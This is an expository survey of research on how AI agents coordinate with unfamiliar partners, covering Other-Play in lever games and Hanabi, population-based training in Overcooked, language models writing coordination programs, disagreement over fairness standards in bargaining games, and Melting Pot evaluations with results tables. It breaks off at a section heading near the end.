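A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner uses it too. Driving on the left is an example. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

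In self-play, the two players learn together. One of the nine better levers gets slightly ahead by chance, which gives each player a reason to pull it more often, and soon both pull it every time. They earn 1, the most the game allows. A separate training run also ends on one of the nine levers, but not necessarily the same one. If a player from one run is paired with a player from the other, they either match every time or never match. Averaged over many pairs, the reward is 1/9, or about 0.11.

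Strangers could do much better by pulling the lever with a reward of 0.9, since it is the only one with that reward. Self-play never teaches them to do this, because familiar partners can get 1 by settling on one of the other levers. If the tenth lever also gave 1, strangers would have no way to single out any lever and could expect only 0.1, a ninth of what they can get when one lever is slightly worse.

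### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes what the agents train for. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the reward two players can expect when their policies π₁ and π₂ meet. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J. Other-Play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a relabelling, which swaps the names of things in the game without changing its rules or payoffs, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1, but it can't move the 0.9 lever. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x. The shuffle spreads the rest of the partner's choices evenly over the other nine levers, so the expected reward is

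0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

This is 0.11 at x = 0, 0.9 at x = 1, and below 0.9 in between. Other-Play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if one side uses Other-Play, the other side can't do better than to use it too. But this guarantee is useful only if the stranger's designer has also chosen Other-Play. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent that meets an ordinary self-play agent scores zero, less than two self-play strangers score on average.

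The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, so partners who know each other give them extra meanings. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

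The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play gives each player its own random shuffle of them in every training game. A convention that depends on one particular colour fails during training, so the agents don't learn it. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The table shows their average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With other agents |
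|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play + card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. It encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on private signals, and it helped more on its own than Other-Play did. Other-Play didn't remove all private signals. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and this convention works however the colours are shuffled because it treats them all alike.

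Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They avoid the problem by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea and got cross-play scores below 3. Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the agents at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* keeps the Other-Play objective but learns the symmetries. With 11 learned symmetries, its Hanabi agents averaged 23.59 with relabelled versions of their training partners.

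*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that two Other-Play runs can end up with incompatible policies even with a full list of symmetries. An eleventh lever that pays either 0.8 or 1 with equal chance would be worth 0.9 on average, but no relabelling could swap it with the lever that always pays 0.9. Both levers would be equally good under the Other-Play objective, so separate runs might choose different ones. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking step for such cases.

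By 2026, agents from different training runs could play Hanabi together almost perfectly. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) tested several methods with less familiar partners. High-entropy self-play rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training, which discourages them from settling on an arbitrary convention. Off-belief learning has agents interpret their partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which makes it hard for a hint to acquire a secret meaning.

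| Training method | With itself | With other seeds | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human players' conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |

High-entropy self-play almost eliminated the gap between seeds, but its agents did no better than ordinary self-play agents when paired with bots trained on human games. Its runs all learn compatible ways of playing that outsiders don't share. A high cross-play score between seeds is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with partners who learned the game in another way.

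### Ad hoc teamwork

Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which one agent joins teammates it doesn't control, studies the partners that Other-Play leaves out. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem with the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They have the same goal but don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language.

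Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents:

1. Draw a task, and draw a team from a pool of existing agents that can do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn and record the team's score.
4. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool.

Zero-shot coordination assumes that both sides have prepared for strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be an old program that nobody can change and that was never meant to work with others, so the agent usually has to learn about it while they play. Suppose the lever game is repeated and the partner is an ordinary self-play agent. A good ad hoc agent would observe which lever the partner pulls, pull the same one, and earn 1 in every round after the first. An Other-Play agent that stayed with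 the 0.9 lever would keep earning nothing.

A good teammate may also have to give something up. In an example from Stone and colleagues, a teacher and a learner take turns playing three slot machines. The teacher knows what each machine pays on average, but the learner doesn't, and only the teacher can use the best one. The teacher wants to maximise the total that both of them earn, so it can be worth playing a worse machine to show the learner what it pays. This apparent generosity isn't evidence of a disposition to help, because helping a partner is good play when players share a reward.

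### Learning from a varied population

Agents can fail with strangers because of unfamiliar situations as well as conventions. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) observe in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play agents control which situations they train in, and that each agent typically plays well only in those. If two cooks always circle a kitchen clockwise, they never meet head-on, so they never learn to step aside. When a stranger walks the other way, they may respond badly, and each bad response can lead to more unfamiliar situations.

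The usual remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to do this, called Fictitious Co-Play. They tested it in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and both receive the same reward for each soup they deliver. The method has two stages:

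1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze all the saved agents and train a new agent to earn as much as possible with them.

The partners differ in their conventions because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they include saved versions. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues then tested it with held-out partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens, both for this agent and for one trained only with the finished partners.

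| Held-out partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row helps separate the two causes of failure. An untrained partner moves roughly at random, so it has no convention for the agent to clash with. The drop from 8.6 to 1.0 must therefore come mainly from situations the agent never met while training with experts.

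Agents trained from different random seeds can still learn the same strategy, though. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) examined groups of four self-play agents in a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. Each group covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one group all four agents had settled on the same landmark. *PopGen* describes this as a collapse in variety, but four random picks would cover 2.7 landmarks on average, so chance is enough to explain it. With random picks, covering all four landmarks would take about eight agents on average.

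The number of agents needed to cover every convention grows quickly with the number of conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each go to a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. If all were equally likely, it would take about 91 training runs on average to see every one. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with strangers only to 236.

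Kang and colleagues deliberately vary the training partners. They choose a state from earlier play and train partners that lose reward for getting close to it, so the partners have to find another way to do the task. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, and always receives the normal reward. As training goes on, the method less often penalizes states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. In the four-goal game, the resulting agents scored 957 with strangers.

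State blocking also did well in Overcooked. The scores below are for agents from different runs of the same method, except in the first row.

| | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with copies | 158 | 287 | 253 | 200 |
| Self-play, with strangers | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, with strangers | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
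| State blocking, with strangers | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

When Kang and colleagues removed the partners that avoid blocked states, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, so the extra variety accounts for the improvement there. State blocking also scored best with partners trained by other methods, though the comparison favours it somewhat because they tuned its settings for each environment. The same tests included two other population methods, MEP, which rewards a population for varied actions, and GAMMA, which generates new partners from a learned model of existing ones. Both are more elaborate than Fictitious Co-Play but did worse in all four kitchens.

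Teiletche and colleagues argue that agents can vary their actions without varying their strategies. Two cooks may take different routes through a kitchen while both only carry onions. Their method, PopGen, therefore has a language model describe different ways to play a game and then write a program for each one. A second model checks recordings of each program to judge whether it behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. The main agent then trains with four of these programs.

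The researchers tested PopGen with 16 partners they had specified without using language models, four for each of four games. One Overcooked partner, for example, only loads the pot, and another only fetches dishes and serves. PopGen matched or beat every rival method with 14 of the 16 partners. In Overcooked, its agents averaged 121 points, compared with 86 for the best rival and 41 for Fictitious Co-Play. With each method's lowest-scoring partner, PopGen agents averaged 31 points and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero, although PopGen's results varied widely from run to run.

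In Overcooked, agents trained with only one or two kinds of partner always failed completely with at least one of the test partners. Results improved sharply with three kinds. But PopGen's lead over the other methods may be partly due to weak baselines. The self-play agents in its experiments spent most of their time on onions and almost never served a soup, even with copies of themselves. Fictitious Co-Play agents that trained with these partners had no reason to learn to load onions, and they never loaded any in the tests.

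Most of this research uses pairs of agents. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to as many as five players, and scores fell as the share of strangers grew. In teams of five, agents trained with a varied population beat self-play agents only when at least three of the players were strangers. With fewer strangers, the familiar teammates could often do the work by themselves.

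### Learning in many environments

Changing the environment throughout training also discourages arbitrary conventions. A habit such as "always use the left-hand pot" doesn't help if the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), an approach from 2025, trains an agent by self-play in many automatically generated kitchens, with no other partners.

In the simplest game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two agents are rewarded for going to the same one of two goals and staying there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved to new places, even with familiar partners. CEC agents, which train in varied environments, coped with the new places but did worse with new partners, so the varied environments had not stopped them from forming conventions.

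Zhang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of variety. They trained a population of agents across many environments, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them in changing environments. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. When both the partners and the goal locations were new, it scored about twice as high as CEC. In Overcooked, it had the best average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and most of its rivals had. It also beat CEC in 100 other kitchens that were new to both, where the agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

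### Policies written by coding agents

The best results so far come from agents that don't learn by reinforcement. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a written description of a game and two hours to write a program that would play it as well as possible with partners that others had written independently. Each model could run its program against itself and revise it, but had no access to the programs from other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

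Their main test was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. Some of its kitchens require the players to establish a convention while they play. The scores in the table are averages over six kitchens. A negative score means the players lost more points than they earned.

| Method | With itself | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
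| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious Co-Play's low score with itself suggests that its agents had trouble with the game as well as with strangers. The programs' scores fell very little when they played with strangers. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and beat the best earlier scores for agents from different runs of one method. This ability is new. A study earlier in 2026 found that programs written by older models coordinated badly even in simple games, and weaker models also did worse in the new tests.

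Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models' training data might explain these results by asking the models to name the six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them, although its programs beat every earlier method. The programs also remained compatible in two newly designed kitchens, where self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with themselves but only 31 and 36 with strangers.

When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves but had a larger gap between that score and their score with strangers. The models can evidently produce either a private convention or a widely compatible policy, depending on what they are asked to do.

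Still, two runs of a language model are not complete strangers, because they share what they learned from a vast amount of text, including ideas about what is normal or obvious. People use such ideas too, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York both head for the same landmark. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such clues by giving the levers no names. The coding agents' success may depend on shared knowledge, which Chirra and colleagues acknowledge could help.

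In Hanabi, a partner may follow conventions that a program's author has not adopted. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points with the bot that follows human players' conventions, compared with 5.2 for off-belief learning. When the model received a written description of those conventions, so that it no longer had to guess them, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play while rewarding them for imitating one of these programs. The best version scored 24.1 with networks trained from other seeds and 22.0 with the bot.

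### A partner who may gain by defecting

None of these methods includes a partner with a reason to defect. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained Overcooked partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes, though these partners don't gain by exploiting the agent. The agent reads a record of its last five episodes with a partner and predicts the best response. It earned 57% of what the ideal agent for each partner would earn, compared with 44% for the best population method, and it improved over the first 15 episodes.

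When players share a reward, an agent does best to fill the gap left by a partner that isn't doing its share, whether the partner is unskilled or expects a different division of labour. PopGen agents learned to do this. They served about eight soups an episode when the other cook only loaded and started the pot, but loaded about five onions and served no soups when the other cook only fetched dishes and served.

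In Clean Up, the same habit would lead an agent to clean the river whenever its partner stayed among the apples, which would reward free-riding. To reciprocate, the agent would have to stop helping. But if it stops too readily, it will treat harmless differences in style as defection, as the Grim agents did in Coins. An agent in a social dilemma therefore has to work out whether an unhelpful stranger is clumsy, used to another convention or taking advantage. Training in Hanabi or Overcooked gives it no practice at this, because no player in those games earns more by leaving the work to someone else.

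## What happens when two reciprocating agents disagree about what is fair?

Agents trained apart may have different rules for what counts as defection, so each may punish behaviour that is fair under the other's rule. In Hanabi, unfamiliar partners fail because their conventions clash, but neither convention favours one player. When reciprocating agents disagree about fairness, each may also do better under its own rule.

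Two reciprocating agents can disagree about what is fair even in a prisoner's dilemma, if one player's help is worth more than the other's. Suppose cooperating costs either player 2 points, but A's cooperation gives B 8 points while B's gives A only 4. If both always cooperate, their combined earnings are as high as possible, but A earns 2 a round and B earns 6. A could equalise their earnings by defecting in two rounds out of five while B always cooperates. Each would then earn 2.8 a round.

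Suppose A follows the equal-split rule, B follows the highest-total rule, and both answer any defection with a defection, as in tit-for-tat. When A takes a round off, B defects in the next round. A sees this as unprovoked and retaliates, and they keep retaliating in turn. Before long, A takes a round off just as B is retaliating. Because both have defected in the same round, both defect from then on and earn nothing.

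*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) points out that equal outcomes are not necessarily fair in an asymmetric game like this one. For such games, it measures fairness by whether the players' earnings stay in the same proportion as under mutual cooperation. By that standard, 2 for A and 6 for B is fair.

### Welfare functions

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe these standards as welfare functions, which rank outcomes by how good they are for the players together. They call it normative disagreement when developers have trained agents separately to follow inconsistent welfare functions. An agent's welfare function determines what it expects of its partner, and therefore what it may punish.

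The problem arises in bargaining problems, where there are several efficient equilibria and the players prefer different ones. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The main example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert (player 1's payoff first):

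| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three common welfare functions recommend three different ways to play:

| Rule | What it maximises | Recommendation | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest total) | Sum of the payoffs | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian (equal split here) | The smaller payoff | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
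| Nash | Product of the payoffs | Each concert half the time | 3, 1.5 |

If player 1 follows the highest-total rule and player 2 follows the equal-split rule, player 1 always chooses Bach, player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, and both earn 0. Punishment can't resolve this, because each player's harshest punishment is to keep making the same choice, which looks exactly like insisting on their own rule. The players would also earn 0 if they swapped rules, even though each would then be aiming for the outcome that favours the other.

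Researchers train agents to different standards. Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agents learned to cooperate by maximising the total payoff, while Hughes and colleagues penalised inequality. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace the total with proportional fairness, which adds the logarithms of the payoffs. This ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the payoffs, so here it would favour splitting the concerts evenly.

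An agent can't justify every selfish demand by appealing to a welfare function. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 would prefer the second. But the second has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum, and Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would select it. An agent could reasonably treat a partner who insists on that equilibrium as a defector.

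The problem doesn't show up in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because the game is symmetric, meaning that if one pair of payoffs is possible, so is the same pair with the players swapped. With Baker's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, which is the best outcome by all three rules. If a symmetric game has two rival equilibria, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players can choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, which is fair under every impartial rule. But this works only if the agents can coordinate on the coin toss, and Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA to fail even in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky.

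### Reciprocators from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in the prisoner's dilemma, Coins, a repeated version of the Bach or Stravinsky game above, and a new asymmetric version of Coins. In the new game, players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one player gains more from it than the other. The game also has a disagreement coin, which only the player of the same colour can take. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff. Under a rule that also counts equality, the player who gains less can sometimes take its own disagreement coin.

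The researchers trained LOLA agents and amTFT(w), a generalised form of amTFT whose cooperative policy maximises a chosen welfare function w. One version maximised the players' total payoff, and the other maximised that total minus a penalty for inequality. To compare results across games, they measured each pair's improvement over failed cooperation as a share of the best possible improvement. They did this for every welfare function used in that game and kept the highest score, so a pair could score 1 by doing perfectly under any one of them.

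In the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated with each other. Reciprocity can therefore extend to an unfamiliar partner trained by the same method, at least when there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when agents from separate runs had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

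LOLA has no stated welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky its training runs ended at different efficient outcomes, and the resulting agents failed to cooperate with one another. So two developers can end up with incompatible standards of fairness without choosing one. In the asymmetric Coins game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so that game gives little evidence about disagreement.

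Agents punished each other for following a different idea of fairness only in the asymmetric Coins game. There, amTFT(w) classified some of its partner's moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial rule. In Bach or Stravinsky, it didn't classify the mismatch as defection, so it didn't punish its partner, and it had no other way to respond.

Agents may also follow a developer's chosen standard of fairness less reliably in practice than these experiments suggest. In Bach or Stravinsky, some runs that aimed for the highest total payoff produced the equal split instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs.

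### Accepting more than one standard

Their remedy, amTFT(W), gives the agent a set W of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one rule from W, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new rule from W.
3. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as ordinary amTFT would.

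By checking for disagreement before punishing, the agent avoids mistaking a different standard of fairness for defection. The table shows the scores in the asymmetric Coins game, where "equality" means the total minus the inequality penalty.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts total only | Second player accepts equality only | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
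| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player accepted only the highest total score as fair and the second accepted only equal scores, they scored 0.12. This rose to 0.69 if the second player accepted both standards, and to 0.91 if the first player did.

With the two rules swapped, the players scored 0.92 without any flexibility, probably because the second player gains less from the cooperation coin. If that player follows the equality rule, it sometimes takes its own coin, and a partner following the highest-total rule punishes it. If it follows the highest-total rule, it takes less than its partner would allow, so the partner has no reason to punish it. Different standards may therefore do little harm when neither agent takes more than the other's rule allows.

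The remedy works only if the two agents' sets of welfare functions overlap. Stastny and colleagues wrote those functions and the switching procedure by hand, and assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards. An agent could still mistake a stranger for a defector if the stranger's standard isn't in its set or if it has misjudged the stranger's rewards.

### The cost of flexibility

An agent that accepts several standards will end up following whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose each player either insists on its favourite rule or accepts both the highest total and the equal split. A flexible player that draws a new rule at random after each mismatch loses two rounds on average before the players agree. After that, they can expect these payoffs per round:

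| | Player 2 insists on equal split | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if they both insist. If its partner is stubborn, player 1 still does better by being flexible, earning an average of 2 instead of 0. But developers who know that other agents are flexible have a reason to make their own stubborn.

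Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off limits any agent whose policy is part of an equilibrium. If player 1's highest-total policy is in equilibrium, player 2 can't earn more than 1 against it, because otherwise player 2 would abandon its own part of that equilibrium. Likewise, player 1 can't earn more than 2 against player 2's equal-split policy. When these two policies meet, player 1 therefore earns at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and they may earn much less. An agent that reaches an efficient outcome with every kind of partner has to give up this protection against exploitation.

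They could reach that limit by repeating a cycle of three rounds, in which they attend Bach once, attend Stravinsky once and deliberately miss each other once. The missed round removes the reward for stubbornness, because each player averages only what it would have received by accepting the other's rule, which is 1 for player 2 under the highest-total rule and 2 for player 1 under the equal split. Both still do better than with constant mismatch.

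DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, reach the same minimum in a different way. They study programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The first two slots are worth (3, 1) and (1, 3) to them, a third is worth (1, 1), and failing to agree is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, they can fall back on the third.

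They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what players expect of each other, a player never loses by being willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, those payoffs are again 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. But reinforcement-learning agents usually see only a stranger's moves, so they would need another way to recognise that the stranger is willing to compromise.

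Developers could also agree on a default standard. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) argues for the egalitarian outcome. It cites earlier proofs that aiming for this outcome is the only equilibrium under one bargaining procedure and a dominant strategy under another. Those results depend on the procedure, though. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always aims for the equal split gets nothing when its partner always aims for the highest total.

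### Later tests

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) later tested parts of this account in *Fairness over Equality*, which studied agents with unequal opportunities. In one version of Harvest, five agents received 0.5 for each apple and five received 1.5. The researchers trained all ten together, using one of two existing methods that reward agents for keeping their earnings close to those of others.

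Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving altogether. Under social value orientation, low-reward and high-reward agents fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward agents to narrow the reward gap. An agent can thus be attacked for earning more even if it is cooperating. Since all ten agents learned together under the same rule, this behavior came from a poor standard of fairness, not a disagreement between strangers.

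As part of their solution, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's recent earnings on a scale from the lowest to the highest it has experienced. Together with their other changes, this removed the difference in how long the two types spent out of play. Applying the same idea to Bach or Stravinsky turns payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The game is now symmetric, and splitting the concerts evenly gives each player 0.75 on average. But both agents have to accept the rescaling. An agent that counts the original points will still prefer a total of 5 to a total of 4, so strangers may also disagree about whether to rescale.

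Agents might also learn a standard from the group they join. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that assume most others follow a shared set of rules and infer those rules from their behavior. The rules include cleaning a river when it gets too dirty and paying those who clean it. Newcomers quickly learned an existing group's rules, and groups whose members began with different beliefs could converge on a common set. The space of possible rules is much larger than W, but all the agents inferred them in the same way. A newcomer that readily adopts local rules could also adopt rules that disadvantage it, as a flexible amTFT(W) agent can.

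*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a game in which two players independently divide a set of disks. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of the value. Playing against recorded human choices, the open-weight language model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative strategy. The human partners were unfamiliar and their interests partly conflicted with the model's, but they couldn't respond to its choices, so neither side could punish the other for an unfair claim.

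## How do trained populations treat unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot?

The partners in the bargaining tests each followed some standard of fairness, but many strangers don't. Melting Pot, a suite of tests introduced in 2021, includes strangers that are free-riders, bullies, unconditional cooperators and bots that reciprocate. Populations that had learned to cooperate among themselves often lost most of the benefit when a few of these strangers joined them. The populations with the highest scores often earned them at the strangers' expense.

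### Substrates, strangers and scores

A Melting Pot test, or scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population consists of the unfamiliar co-players, called bots. Researchers may train their own agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. The agents never meet the bots before the test, and they can't keep learning during it.

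Leibo and colleagues score a scenario by what the average focal agent earns:

focal score = (1/m) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all the players. Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in an episode, cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal agents. E is the average over random draws of players from the two populations. Because the formula multiplies each bot's reward by zero, harm to a bot affects the score only if it changes the focal agents' rewards.

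In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to recognize the bots' conventions and adapt to them. Some scenarios divide the places equally. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one focal agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

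Universalization shows when a group depends on a fixed division of labour. In Clean Up, the best population in the 2021 tests earned 188.6 apples per agent when all seven of its members played together, but only 13.5 when copies of a single member filled the seven places. The group needs some players to clean and others to pick apples, and copies of a specialist can't do both. Ordinary scenarios penalise specialists too, because the evaluator draws each focal agent separately and may draw no cleaners.

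Researchers still use Melting Pot and its design. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested its agents with three of the suite's official bots in a mining game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied the design to language models, again separating the environment from the unfamiliar co-players.

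### Building a stranger that reciprocates

Leibo and colleagues made the bots by reinforcement learning as well, in three steps:

1. They decide how the bot should behave and choose a training reward that produces the behaviour. A bot that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, learns from an extra reward for playing rock.
2. If the behaviour depends on what others do, they train one network to pursue several goals, switching between them at random. A short script then selects the goal during the game.
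3. They watch the bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

The reciprocating bot in Clean Up came from this process. Its script makes it clean the river while at least one other player is cleaning, and go for apples otherwise. A "suspicious" version cleans only if at least two others do. The script gets information about who has cleaned directly from the game, but a focal agent sees only the part of the map around it and has to work out from the image that the bot's help is conditional.

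One suspicious reciprocator can change what is best for a whole group. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number in Clean Up, so a focal agent may have learned to go back to the apples whenever it sees three. If the third cleaner is a suspicious reciprocator, it also leaves once the agent does, because only one other player is still cleaning. That player can't keep up with the pollution alone. The group does better to keep three cleaners, even though two would be enough if all its members were familiar.

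Another scenario penalises agents that are too quick to retaliate. Three focal agents join four bots that alternate between eating for 250 steps and cleaning for 250, starting with eating. An agent that permanently stops cooperating after a single defection would give up on the bots before their first turn at cleaning. It would do much better to clean while they eat and eat while they clean.

### A worked example: two strangers in an orchard

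Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose, while OPRE was designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version, in which an agent learned from its own reward, and a shared-reward version, in which every agent learned from the group's average. Purely competitive substrates had no shared-reward version because the average reward in them is always zero.

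Commons Harvest: Open is a 16-player version of the Harvest game, in which apples grow back only if the players leave some unpicked. The bots in its scenarios readily zap other players out of the game for a while and harvest without restraint. The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent for agents trained with V-MPO and agents that moved at random.

| Players | Selfish | Shared reward | Random moves |
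|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar agents | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 focal agents, 2 bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 focal agents, 6 bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

When they played only with each other, the selfish agents earned about half as much as agents moving at random, presumably because they had learned to strip the patches efficiently. The shared-reward agents had learned restraint and earned four times as much as the selfish ones. When bots replaced two of the 16 players, each remaining shared-reward agent collected about 41 fewer apples. With six bots, the shared-reward agents earned less than the selfish ones.

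The selfish agents' score hardly changed between training and testing because they had already ruined the orchard on their own, leaving little for the bots to damage. A small drop in score suggests robustness to strangers only if the agents were cooperating during training.

Leibo and colleagues describe how agents can protect the orchard by harvesting with restraint and zapping the bots when they come too close to a patch. This is a form of reciprocity, since it treats those who cooperate differently from those who don't. The shared-reward agents had little reason to learn it because everyone in their training group had the same interests.

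### Why shared-reward agents did worse

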